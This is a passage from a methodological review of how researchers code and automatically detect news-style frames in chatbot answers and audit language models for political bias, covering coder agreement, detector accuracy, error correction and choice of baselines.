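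| 2, same-sex marriage | 6,298 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 3, immigration | 5,549 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

Card and colleagues reasonably call this measure overly harsh, because their codebook gave little guidance on where a passage should begin and end, but scores this low still make the corpus a poor guide to exactly which words convey a frame. The same-sex marriage articles had the lowest score despite the extra feedback in stage 2, so training did not make up for the difficulty of the issue.

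### Mistakes and differences of reading

Content analysts have traditionally treated disagreement between coders as a fault in the coding. Lombard and colleagues cite the view that high disagreement points to weak definitions, categories or training, and they hold that findings cannot count as valid until researchers establish reliability. Card and colleagues accept that some of their coders' disagreements were mistakes. But they think many were valid and informative differences of interpretation, since the same article can suggest different frames to different readers.

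Two of the study's coders independently read a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial that gives some support to both views, as a chatbot's answer easily could. The editorial grants that critics of illegal immigration have good arguments for stricter policies, then mentions immigration's effects on the economy and culture. It adds that immigrants supply labour and pay taxes but also use public services, that economists disagree about the net effect, and that both sides have rational arguments.

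The coders agreed exactly on which passages were economic. For the passage about the critics, one chose policy prescription and the other public opinion. Policy prescription seems the better choice, because the codebook's public opinion dimension mainly covers general attitudes and polls. The second coder also gave the sentence about pupils, patients and other users of public services a capacity code as well as an economic one, which is a reasonable addition and does not contradict the first coder's reading. Both coders noticed the reference to culture, but one highlighted 50 more characters, which counts as 2,500 units of disagreement under the passage measure. A single agreement score combines a probable mistake, a second valid reading and a trivial difference in highlighting.

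Forcing coders to choose one frame creates some of the disagreement. In *Framing the News*, Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez (2023) studied 1,786 headlines about opposition to Covid vaccines from newspapers in five European countries, translated into English where necessary. Two researchers gave each headline one of Semetko and Valkenburg's five frames or "no frame". After the second phase of training, their reliability on 50 headlines was 0.58 (the study does not name the statistic). Some disagreements came from misunderstood definitions, but in others both coders had valid arguments. Reliability rose to 0.66 in the next phase, and each coder then labelled half of the headlines alone, so any personal habit of one coder affected half the data unchecked.

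Researchers can also easily mistake a coding error for a difference of perspective. For *Generalizability of Media Frames*, a Brazilian and a Portuguese student coded 300 short Brazilian news articles with a nine-page version of the Policy Frames Codebook. One article was about an increase in *bolsas*, meaning student scholarships. The Brazilian coder labelled it policy prescription, while the Portuguese coder took the word to mean the stock exchange and labelled it economic. A short note on vocabulary would have prevented this error, but Daffara and colleagues see the disagreement as an argument for keeping both coders' labels.

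Alpha for the primary frame in this corpus was 0.78, well above the figures for the Media Frames Corpus, but it was calculated from the students' final labels, which they had revised after discussing difficult cases in each round. Daffara and colleagues also point out that the same two students worked together throughout and may have adapted to each other. The students still often disagreed on whether to label an article as crime or legality, fairness or quality of life, and policy prescription or economic. Each student spent 27 hours on the 300 articles.

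Mahmoud and colleagues found lower agreement with a smaller unit, the single sentence. Alpha for whether a sentence contained any temporal frame was 0.605 in English and 0.720 in German. For individual frames, it averaged 0.494 in English and 0.588 in German.

A low agreement score should first prompt a search for mistakes and unclear rules, as the traditional view holds, because these explain some of the disagreement in every project that examined its causes. But Card and colleagues are right that better rules will not remove all of it. Researchers can better distinguish these errors from differences in interpretation by letting coders assign several frames and asking them to code some texts again weeks later. A coder who makes the same unusual choice twice probably has a stable reading of the text, while one who switches was probably unsure.

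Consistent differences between coders can distort a comparison of language models more than occasional mistakes can. In the Media Frames Corpus, the average number of frames a coder found per article ranged from 2.0 to 3.7. If the coder with the lowest average handled all of one model's answers and the coder with the highest handled all of another's, the second model would appear to use almost twice as many frames, even if both used the same number. Researchers can prevent this by mixing the answers, hiding which model wrote them and giving each coder the same share from every model. Random mistakes will then mostly make real differences between models look smaller, and a larger sample makes those differences easier to detect.

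## How automated frame detectors work and how accurate they are

Testing several language models on many issues can produce tens of thousands of answers, which is too many to code by hand. Researchers usually code a sample by hand and use a frame detector, meaning any software that assigns frames to text, to code the rest. They judge a detector by how well it reproduces the human codes, so its accuracy score is less meaningful when the coders disagree with each other.

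### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose human coders find a fairness frame in 40 of 200 answers. A detector flags 46 answers, including 30 of those 40. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that have the frame, is 30/46, or 0.65. Its recall, the share of answers with the frame that it flags, is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.70. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all frames.

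F1 ignores the answers that coders and detector both leave unflagged, so a detector cannot get a good score by never flagging a rare frame. But F1 doesn't show whether a detector flags a frame too often or too rarely. A detector with precision 0.6 and recall 0.9 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6. The number of answers a detector flags equals the number that have the frame, multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The first detector would therefore report the frame 1.5 times as often as the coders, and the second two-thirds as often.

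### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list. Researchers choose terms that suggest a frame, and the software counts them in each text and assigns the frame when the count is high enough. Sinelnik and Hovy (2024), in *Narratives at Conflict*, built such lists from the human-coded passages in the Media Frames Corpus. For each frame they took the 250 words with the highest score on this measure:

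score = log (word's share of all words in passages with the frame / word's share of all words in the corpus)

They translated the lists into Russian, French, Spanish and Italian, then replaced the translations with words that appear in similar contexts on websites in each language. Three words from a list counted as a sign of the frame. The French list for the political frame included "Hollande", a former president, but also "Manitoba", a Canadian province.

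A word list misses any phrasing that its compilers didn't anticipate. For example, "Nobody who works a full week should be poor" makes a fairness argument without the words "fair", "equal" or "just". Lists also ignore context, so "fairness has nothing to do with it" would count towards a fairness frame. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines, used word lists for the easier task of finding mentions of social groups, and they still missed many. Its 26 terms for migrants produced no false matches but had a recall of only 0.67, and its 14 terms for workers had a recall of 0.49.

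Topic models group words that tend to occur together. They need only a collection of texts, without a predefined list or human codes. Kunjar and colleagues ran a topic model on 2,224 American news articles about mpox (formerly monkeypox). One group contained "gay", "sex", "aids", "men", "hiv" and "stigma", which they matched to a frame about sexual stigma and transmission. In all, they found rough matches for four of their seven frames. But the words do not show whether an article warns against stigma or spreads it, so someone still has to read the articles.

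Frames proposed by a language model are more readable but can be misleading. A Llama model read 100 of the mpox articles and produced 11 frames with full descriptions, which seemed to cover five of the seven human frames. Kunjar and colleagues then had the same model code articles with both codebooks. The average kappa on those five frames was only 0.39, so the categories were quite different despite their similar names.

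A trained classifier learns from texts that people have coded. It then assigns each frame a probability for a new text, and a cut-off turns that probability into a yes or a no. Naive Bayes, an old and simple type, treats every word as independent evidence and ignores word order. Newer classifiers such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa process each word in context, so they can distinguish "supportive" from "not supportive". Akter and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *A Study on Scaling Up Multilingual News Framing Analysis*, trained RoBERTa on sentences from the Media Frames Corpus and got 69.5% of test sentences right. Adding about 5,000 similar sentences that students had collected and coded raised this to 73.2%.

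Trained classifiers can find only the frames that appear in their training texts, and they are less accurate on unfamiliar material. The classifier in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) had an accuracy of 67% on the Media Frames Corpus but 53% on 300 Brazilian articles hand-coded by two students. It was especially inaccurate on morality, fairness and quality of life, which are common in arguments about contested issues. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists whose classifier uses nine broader frames and reaches an average macro-F1 of about 0.60 across nine languages.

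A prompted language model needs only instructions, frame definitions and the text, and it can return a label with a reason and a supporting quotation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to code speeches about AI and work from 33 parliaments. The model recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and which responses the speech proposed, such as regulation or training, and quoted an excerpt as evidence. Human coders had first revised the codebook to settle difficult cases. This step is necessary because a model has access only to the written definitions, not to any unwritten agreements among the coders.

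Lenient scoring can make prompted models look better than they are. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on the Media Frames Corpus, letting it assign any number of frames to each article. For 95.7% of articles, at least one of its frames matched one of up to three human labels. But four frames picked at random from the fifteen available would match at least one of three labels 64% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative. The model's recall was 0.62 and its precision was 0.42, so most of the frames it assigned were not among the human labels.

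### The mpox comparison

Kunjar and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same articles. Two of the researchers read mpox coverage from May to October 2022 and wrote a codebook with seven issue-specific frames. Both then coded 100 articles for the presence of each frame, discussed their disagreements and recoded the articles. The detectors were tested against the final codes of the first author, who also coded another 400 articles to train them. The table gives each method's agreement with the first author's final codes, except in the human rows, which give the two coders' agreement with each other.

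| Coder or detector | Raw agreement | Average kappa | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans before discussion | 86% | 0.57 | 0.39 (global relations) | 0.74 (racial disparities) |
| Humans after discussion | 95% | 0.84 | 0.71 (global relations) | 0.94 (human interest) |
| Naive Bayes | 83% | 0.28 | −0.02 (global relations) | 0.55 (sexual stigma) |
| BERT | 85% | 0.41 | 0.00 (global relations) | 0.77 (racial disparities) |
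| DeBERTa | 86% | 0.45 | 0.22 (broader health issues) | 0.61 (sexual stigma) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 81% | 0.46 | 0.24 (global relations) | 0.75 (racial disparities) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training | 82% | 0.48 | 0.24 (global relations) | 0.72 (racial disparities) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 80% | 0.52 | 0.25 (global relations) | 0.85 (racial disparities) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 87% | 0.63 | 0.42 (epidemic preparedness) | 0.95 (racial disparities) |

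Raw agreement with human codes is an almost useless measure of accuracy here. Naive Bayes matched the codes 83% of the time, mainly because most frames are absent from most articles. For the global relations frame, it matched them 89% of the time but did not correctly identify any of the ten articles that had the frame.

Claude had the best average of any detector, but its results varied widely by frame. It was almost perfect on racial disparities and the debate over the name "monkeypox", which have distinctive vocabulary. On sexual stigma and epidemic preparedness, the two most common frames, its kappa was 0.47 and 0.42. DeBERTa, a far smaller model trained on the 400 coded articles, did better on both, with 0.61 and 0.52.

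The human score of 0.84 makes the detectors look worse than they are. It comes from two people who wrote the codebook together and had already discussed their disagreements, and one of them also set the standard. Before the discussion, their kappa was 0.57, slightly below Claude's 0.63. Kunjar and colleagues argue that discussion made the human coding reliable, and that models failed because they could not take part in it in the same way. Giving Llama feedback on its mistakes did not improve its kappa. Having another model review Llama's codes raised recall to 0.97 but cut precision to 0.39, because the reviewer approved far too many frames.

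Detectors were much better at recognising an article's topic than its frame, so a detector that does well on topics may still do poorly on frames. In judging whether an article was mainly about mpox, every detector had a kappa of at least 0.80, and Naive Bayes (0.90) slightly outperformed Claude (0.88).

Claude's errors would also distort a count of frames. The human coders found sexual stigma in 38 of the 100 articles and epidemic preparedness in 31. Claude's precision and recall imply that it found sexual stigma in about 62 and preparedness in about 22. A researcher who trusted Claude would conclude that sexual stigma was almost three times as common as preparedness, when the coders found them nearly equally common. The test is small, though. Only nine articles had the human interest frame, so one more miss would lower recall on that frame by 11 percentage points.

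### Later models and reasoning prompts

Results published in 2026 differ on how accurately language models now detect frames. Mahmoud and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label sentences with their eight temporal frames, such as urgency and nostalgia, without giving it any training examples. Its precision was 0.34, its recall 0.67 and its F1 0.45, so it assigned frames about twice as often as the human coders did. Classifiers trained on the coded sentences did substantially better. But on sentences that contained a temporal frame, the human coders agreed with each other at an F1 of only 0.40 in English and 0.44 in German. The human and model measures are not identical, but a model can hardly be expected to reproduce labels closely when human coders agree on them so little.

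Models score much higher when someone first settles the difficult cases. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people sorted 153 items into categories such as blame and reassurance. They disagreed on 67 of them, for a kappa of 0.48. A third analyst resolved these cases by applying the codebook's rules strictly, and the language model's kappa with the resulting labels was 0.89. This shows that a model can follow explicit rules closely, but it is weaker evidence of whether readers would agree with the labels. The model also still underestimated blame by about 17%.

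*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports the highest figures, with the best low-cost models matching 97% to 99% of the labels on interpretive coding tasks. But an item received a label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it. The test therefore leaves out items on which strong models differ, and mostly shows that cheap models can reproduce the judgements of expensive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 have much more capable successors, which would probably score higher on the mpox and temporal frames but could not remove disagreement that comes from the codebook itself.

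Another way to improve a detector is to make it reason in fixed steps. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, tried this with Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card. They prompted it to summarise the article, name at least two possible frames, and explain why one fitted best before giving its answer. They tested it on 700 immigration articles from the Media Frames Corpus, 50 for each of 14 frames.

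With the reasoning prompt, the model matched the corpus's primary frame in 36% of articles, compared with 28% for both a plain prompt and a prompt with five examples. F1 was 0.28 with the reasoning prompt and 0.19 with the plain prompt. On a sample with the corpus's natural mix of frames, the gap was smaller, with 42% for the reasoning prompt and 40% for the plain prompt, because a model can do fairly well there by choosing common frames. Many errors were between neighbouring categories. For example, the model labelled 17 of the 50 policy prescription articles as political, which is understandable in news about immigration bills.

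Alonso del Barrio and colleagues also asked ten annotators to code ten articles and then read the model's reasoning. The annotators rated the reasoning at about 4 out of 5 for making sense, although the researchers had deliberately included five articles on which the model disagreed with the corpus labels. On one article, the seven annotators who had chosen a different frame from the model rated their willingness to switch at 4 out of 5 on average. Such reasoning can help a researcher find a second valid reading. But the model's explanations were persuasive even though it disagreed with the corpus labels on most articles, so coders who label articles to test a detector should finish before they see its reasoning.

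### When detectors disagree

Comparing two detectors can reveal errors even when nobody has coded the texts by hand. Sinelnik and Hovy ran their word lists and a trained classifier, both derived from the Media Frames Corpus, on about 8,000 articles that an EU monitoring project had identified as pro-Kremlin disinformation. The two detectors assigned the same dominant frame to only 18.8% of the Russian articles, 16.5% of the Spanish, 13.0% of the Italian and 10.0% of the French. Random choice among 14 equally likely frames would produce about 7% agreement.

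Some of this disagreement comes from the design. One detector counted words and the other counted sentences, both broke ties at random, and one worked in the original language while the other needed English translations. These 2024 results are also weak evidence of how accurate current language models are. But they show that a chart of "dominant frames" can depend mostly on which software is used, even when the frame labels and training data are the same.

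High agreement between detectors does not prove accuracy either. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, kappa for threat framing and loaded words was 0.14 to 0.18 higher between language models than between models and human coders. The difference was close to zero for blame and rhetorical questions. The models apparently shared an interpretation of threat and loaded language that differed from the human coders' interpretation. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), another study of French headlines, used a majority vote of three models from different companies. It acknowledges that voting removes one model's quirks but not a bias that all three share.

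### Missed omissions

Detectors are especially likely to miss what a text leaves out. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias detector in which three language model agents look for biased wording, weak evidence and framing, and then debate the verdict. Without training on the test material, the detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on 1,000 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or neutral.

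On the full set of 4,121 sentences, the detector missed 341 biased ones. The researchers examined 100 of these and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the selection of sources and 22 to subtle framing. They explain that a detector can recognise an omission only if it knows what is missing, which usually requires information from outside the text. Their scoring rule probably adds to the problem, because an agent's vote that a sentence is biased counts only if the agent quotes evidence from that sentence, and omitted information can't be quoted. The figures cover only missed cases, so they don't show what share of all omissions the detector misses.

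Omissions are easier to detect with a second text for comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares the impression readers get from a headline and photograph with the one they get from the fuller context. It calls the pair misleading if the context overturns a reader's view of what happened, who was responsible or how serious it was. A chatbot's answer on the minimum wage has no fuller version, so a researcher would have to supply a reference text or a list of considerations the answer could have included.

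### How errors distort a comparison of models

A researcher who compares models needs accurate rates, and a detector with a respectable F1 can still get these wrong. Two error measures determine the result. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of texts without the frame that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

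observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the share of answers flagged correctly, and the second is the share flagged by mistake. In the example of 200 answers, 40 had the fairness frame, so the true rate was 20%. The detector found 30 of those 40 (sensitivity 0.75) and left 144 of the other 160 unflagged (specificity 0.90). The observed rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.23, or 46 of the 200 answers. The table applies the formula to three invented models.

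| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.90 | 20% | 23% |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 40% | 36% |
| Model C | 0.75 | 0.80 | 20% | 31% |

Models A and B differ by 20 points, but the detector shows only 13. To see why, subtract one observed rate from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With these figures the multiplier is 0.65. A detector that is better than chance and has the same error rates on both models makes a real difference look smaller, but does not reverse it or create a false one. In an example from *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95 shrink a difference of 8 points to 3.6.

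A more serious problem arises when the detector makes more false alarms on one model's style than on another's. Models A and C both use the fairness frame in 20% of their answers, but the detector reports 23% for A and 31% for C. This could happen if C often ended its answers with a stock phrase about respecting everyone, and the detector counted the phrase as a fairness frame. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the detector's errors, so collecting more answers would make it look more certain without removing it.

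Unequal errors between types of text can even reverse a real difference. Yeste and Rosso tested classifiers on sentences from news and party manifestos that experts had coded for values. The experts found appeals to excitement and novelty 4.8 percentage points more often in manifestos than in news, but the language model Gemma-2-9B found them 3.2 points more often in news. A trained classifier's results also depend on its cut-off. With the usual default, the classifier found 39% too few mentions of values overall, while with the cut-off that gave the best macro-F1, it found 28% too many.

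False alarms distort estimates most when a frame is rare. With Model A's sensitivity and specificity, a frame present in 2% of answers would be flagged in 11.3%, and about 87% of the flagged answers would be false alarms. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, had the same problem. Its language model flagged signs of homelessness in 9.7% of incidents, but the estimate fell to 2.9% after correction for the model's errors.

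Solving the formula for the true rate gives the usual correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model A, this correction turns 23% back into 20%. But applying A's error rates to Model C would turn 31% into 32%, increasing the false difference between the models. Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in real data, where corrections that assumed equal error rates exaggerated differences between groups by up to 3.9 times.

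The safer method is to hand-code a random sample of every model's answers and use it to correct the detector's estimate for that model. Suppose the detector flags 31% of Model C's 5,000 answers. Coders read 200 of them and find the frame in 40, while the detector flags 62 of the same 200. The detector overstates the rate by 11 points, so the corrected estimate is 20%. When Yeste and Rosso corrected each group's estimate with its own coded documents, they detected 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for uncorrected counts. About 20 documents per group were enough to improve on uncorrected counts for the clearest differences, but small differences need far more documents. Even with 200 coded answers, the correction for Model C has a standard error of about three points, so a five-point difference between two models could still be due to chance.

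## Whether frame codes made for news are valid for chatbot answers

Correcting a detector's counts brings them closer to the human codes, but those codes may not suit a chatbot's answers because researchers designed them for news. A claim of model bias based on these codes requires evidence that the codes capture what the model's answers emphasise, that the model's frames differ from a suitable baseline by more than chance, and that the difference favours one side.

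### Comparing two frame distributions

Suppose coders assign a primary frame to each of two invented models' answers about immigration.

| Primary frame | Model X | Model Y | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Crime | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Fairness | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Morality | 10% | 10% | 0 |

A common way to summarise the gap is the total variation distance:

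total variation distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences

Here it is half of 40, or 20 percentage points, so at least 20% of Model X's answers would need a different primary frame for the two distributions to match.

Two samples of 100 answers from Model X alone would be about nine points apart on average by chance. To test whether chance could also explain the 20-point distance between the two models, a researcher can randomly swap their answers to the same prompt, recalculate the distance, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often it reaches 20.

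The result also depends on the codebook. If a broader category such as "burdens on society" covered both the economic and the crime answers, it would include 60% of Model X's answers and 65% of Model Y's, and the distance would fall to five points.

### Who a frame favours

Neither the total variation distance nor most of the frames show which side an answer favours. An economic frame can present immigrants as taxpayers or as a cost to taxpayers, so Model X's extra economic answers could favour either side. A crime frame can likewise concern offences by immigrants or against them.

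*Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (Roy and Goldwasser, 2020) gives two news passages on immigration that both use an economic frame. One, adapted from the left-wing site Alternet, describes undocumented workers who earn less than the minimum wage. The other, from the right-wing site Breitbart, blames immigration for the stagnant wages of American workers.

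They looked for the same pattern in 21,645 articles about immigration, abortion and gun control from left- and right-leaning American outlets. For each frame, they ranked the associated words by prominence in each side's articles. On immigration, the two sides' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. For phrases of two or three words, such as "minimum wage" and "stagnant wages", the correlation was only 0.25. Some of that drop is probably because phrases are rarer than single words and so harder to rank reliably. A simple classifier that guessed which side an article came from had an F1 of 85% with the phrases and 82% with the single words. The vocabulary of a broad frame therefore contains clues about the side that a count of frames doesn't capture.

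Arora and colleagues found that right-leaning publishers used the security and defence frame for immigration much more than left-leaning and centrist ones. Among issue-specific frames, left-leaning and centrist publishers stressed a humanitarian crisis more, while right-leaning publishers more often stressed immigrants as an economic burden or a threat to national security. These are patterns in what publishers wrote, though, and a model might bring up crime only to rebut a claim about it.

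A frame label can suggest the opposite of an article's message. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) describe an article with a "polar bear" frame, which normally presents animals as victims of climate change, but the article argues that the animals are doing fine and that climate scientists are misleading the public. In 100 American articles on climate change, Otmakhova and Frermann found little systematic relationship between Semetko and Valkenburg's generic frames and the story each article told about heroes, villains and victims. Some elements of the story closely matched the outlets' politics. For example, opposition to climate action, which is itself a stance, appeared in most articles from right-leaning outlets and in none from left or centre-left outlets.

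Coders can reduce this problem by recording the point each answer makes within a frame, for example "economic: immigrants pay taxes" or "economic: immigrants use services". Researchers can then check which side usually makes that point. *Fair and Balanced?*, a study of American media bias, describes a similar method used by Groseclose and Milyo, who compared the policy groups that news outlets cited with those cited by members of Congress of known leanings.

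### Choosing a baseline

Even a frame that clearly helps one side is not evidence of bias without a baseline. Other models are the easiest baseline, because they can answer the same prompts and coders can apply the same rules to their answers. But this comparison misses any lean that all the models share. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether 11 models gave equal help to paired requests for and against a position. It found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs, concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for all 11 models.

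News coverage suits the codebooks better. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for neutral summaries of centrist outlets' reports on 1,018 political events, then measured the summaries' similarity to left- and right-leaning outlets' reports on the same events. This can show which side's coverage a summary resembles, but the midpoint between two groups of outlets need not be neutral. News also omits things, and a model that matched it perfectly would repeat those omissions. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes the political scientist Tim Groeling's problem of the "unobserved population", which is that researchers can see what journalists published but not easily what they ignored.

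Public opinion is harder to use because polls usually record people's positions rather than the considerations behind them. A researcher could ask people to explain their views in their own words and code the replies, but the codes would still only describe the public. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* objects on this ground to measuring media bias as distance from the centre of American political opinion, since content can differ from its audience's views without distorting the news. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, similarly point out that neither the zero point of a political quiz nor the distribution of public opinion is neutral in itself.

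An even split seems fairer, and the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, calls it a straightforward baseline for coverage of rival candidates, but it works less well for issues. Nothing suggests that a codebook's fourteen dimensions should each get a fourteenth of an answer, and dividing one dimension in two would change every share. An even split between arguments for and against makes more sense, but it can give a fringe view too much space. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) instead draws on Wikipedia's neutrality policy and judges articles by whether they present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, which still requires someone to decide which viewpoints are significant.

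Another option is to measure where a text falls between two openly partisan ones. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a language model judge compares an answer with a left-wing and a right-wing text and scores it from 1 to 5. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on a topic. They trained a classifier on the partisan passages and used it to locate the neutral ones on a scale between the two sides. Both methods depend on how strong the partisan texts are. If a model writes a strong case for immigration and a weak case against it, the midpoint between them leans towards immigration.

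Stray and colleagues use readers' approval as the baseline. They call an answer neutral if the two sides approve of it equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues, with approval scored from 0 to 1. GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side. When told to write one paragraph for each side, the model scored 0.69 and 0.68.

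With this method, researchers don't have to decide which side each frame favours. But approval can fall for reasons other than slant. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute drops this large to readers' dislike of seeing the other side included at all.

Comparing models with each other is enough to show that one frames immigration differently from another. A claim that a model is biased needs more support, and it is stronger if the model shows the same lean when compared with two baselines that have different weaknesses, such as news coverage and balanced approval.

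### Answers without a primary frame

News articles usually put the most important content first, a structure journalists call the inverted pyramid. Otmakhova and Frermann's coders relied on this order, and on the amount of text about each character, to decide whether an article focused on its hero, villain or victim. The order of points in a chatbot's answer may be a much weaker sign of its focus, particularly if the answer is a list.

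A chatbot might answer a question about immigration with six bullet points of equal length, on tax revenue, wages, crime, fairness to legal applicants, duties to refugees and cultural change. This answer has at least five frames and no obvious primary one. A coder who must choose one might pick the economic frame because tax revenue comes first. If another model made the same six points but began with crime, the coder might pick crime. The 20-point distance between Models X and Y could then come mostly from the order of their lists. Newspaper coders had similar trouble with the *Denver Post* editorial that set out both sides' arguments on immigration, but such texts are probably more common among chatbot answers than in news.

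Coding each sentence or bullet point separately avoids the forced choice, although coders tend to agree less on small units. Coders can also record how much of the answer each frame takes up and whether it appears in the conclusion, where it may matter more.

Some coding rules made for news would discard much of a chatbot's answer. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' coders skipped quoted speech. If coders also skipped every sentence that begins "supporters argue", they could miss most of the arguments in a two-sided answer. A better rule would be to code these sentences and note the attribution, since a model gives a point more authority by stating it as fact than by attributing it to critics.

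The Policy Frames Codebook also reflects its use on American news. Card and colleagues had coders mark articles about foreign countries as irrelevant, and their version of the external regulation dimension covers American foreign policy and reputation. Their political dimension, which includes lobbying and elections, was among the most common in the corpus. A chatbot asked for the arguments about immigration may never mention an election, so a lower share of political frames than in the news would reflect genre rather than bias.

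### Length and the user's wording

Longer answers have room for more frames. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a fairness frame. A five-sentence answer then has a 41% chance of containing at least one, and a twenty-sentence answer has an 88% chance, even though the emphasis per sentence is the same. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the share of sentences with each frame.

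Researchers can also ask for answers of a fixed length, as *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) did in a role-play test of political values. But a model told to write 50 words may drop considerations it would normally include, so the results may not describe what users see. For an audit of ordinary use, it is better to code answers of unrestricted length sentence by sentence.

The user's question can also supply a frame. Almost any model will answer "What do immigrants cost the taxpayer?" in economic terms. Loaded wording also affects stance. In *Framing the Narrative*, wording that favoured a proposal shifted stance by an average of 0.74 points, compared with 0.23 for wording that opposed it. *NewsBench* (2026) accounts for such differences by sorting prompts into types, such as factual, loaded and open-ended, and applying a different standard of neutrality to each. Researchers studying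 frames can similarly code the prompt as well as the answer, and separate the frames the prompt contains from those the model adds.

Even prompts meant to be neutral vary a great deal. Amayuelas and colleagues gave each model ten neutral prompts per topic and language, which differed in wording, the type of text requested and the aspect to discuss, such as mitigation when the topic was climate change. Differences among texts on the same topic, from the same model and in the same language, made up 88% of the variation in their neutral scores. This figure did not change when they turned off random sampling, so the differences come mostly from the prompts. An audit therefore needs many prompts per issue, with the same ones given to every model.

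### Language models as coders

Researchers often use a language model as the coder, and it may share the leanings it is supposed to detect. It may also code a statement by its party label instead of its text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave two GPT and two Llama models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Crediting a statement to the Greens made the models about 46 percentage points more likely to call it positive. In an earlier experiment, the same label made human coders 22 points more likely to do so. The names of centrist parties also changed the models' codes, but not the humans'. These models are old, but the risk is relevant to chatbot answers that credit arguments to named parties.

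*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested a wider range of sources. Four models, including o3-mini and Deepseek Reasoner, wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. When the prompt named no source, average agreement was mostly above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. Deepseek's average fell by 6 points overall and by 24 on international relations. Deepseek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

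These ratings measure agreement with a statement, not frames, but they give researchers a good reason to hide the source of every text.

Models can often recognise slanted writing and still prefer it. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven small models write articles from different political perspectives and later pick their favourites without being told how the articles were written. Given a Democratic and a Republican version, every model picked the Democratic one more often, between 52% and 76% of the time. The Democratic articles may have been better written or less slanted, so this does not prove a political preference. In another test, models were right 68% to 85% of the time when asked to find the neutral article in a set with a socialist and a capitalist one, but their agreement with human annotators was only moderate (kappa 0.40 to 0.47).

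Judges can also misplace the centre. Khetan and Khetan had three judges score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The balanced text averaged 15.5. If the same error applied to real answers, it would account for more than half of Claude's score of 24.8. But the test included only one balanced text, which may itself have leaned left.

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found a different error when nine models labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The best model matched the reference labels only 48% of the time, and all the commercial models overused "centre". Most of them also agreed with each other. In a second test, Gemini 3 Pro judged summaries that models had written with a deliberate slant. It recognised 89% of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries but only 61% of its right-leaning ones. GPT-5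 may have written weaker right-leaning summaries, or Gemini may have been worse at recognising them, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Several precautions help. *Poli-Bias* used a judge from a company whose models were not in the test, repeated the scoring with a second judge, and masked country names, which made little difference to the scores. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* chose judges partly for their different political leanings. A second judge mainly helps show which results are stable. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, three judges graded the same pairs and rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of them as even-handed, so the most critical judge found about five times as many unequal pairs as the most lenient. But all three found the same problem topics and the same direction of imbalance.

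### Testing coders on known frames

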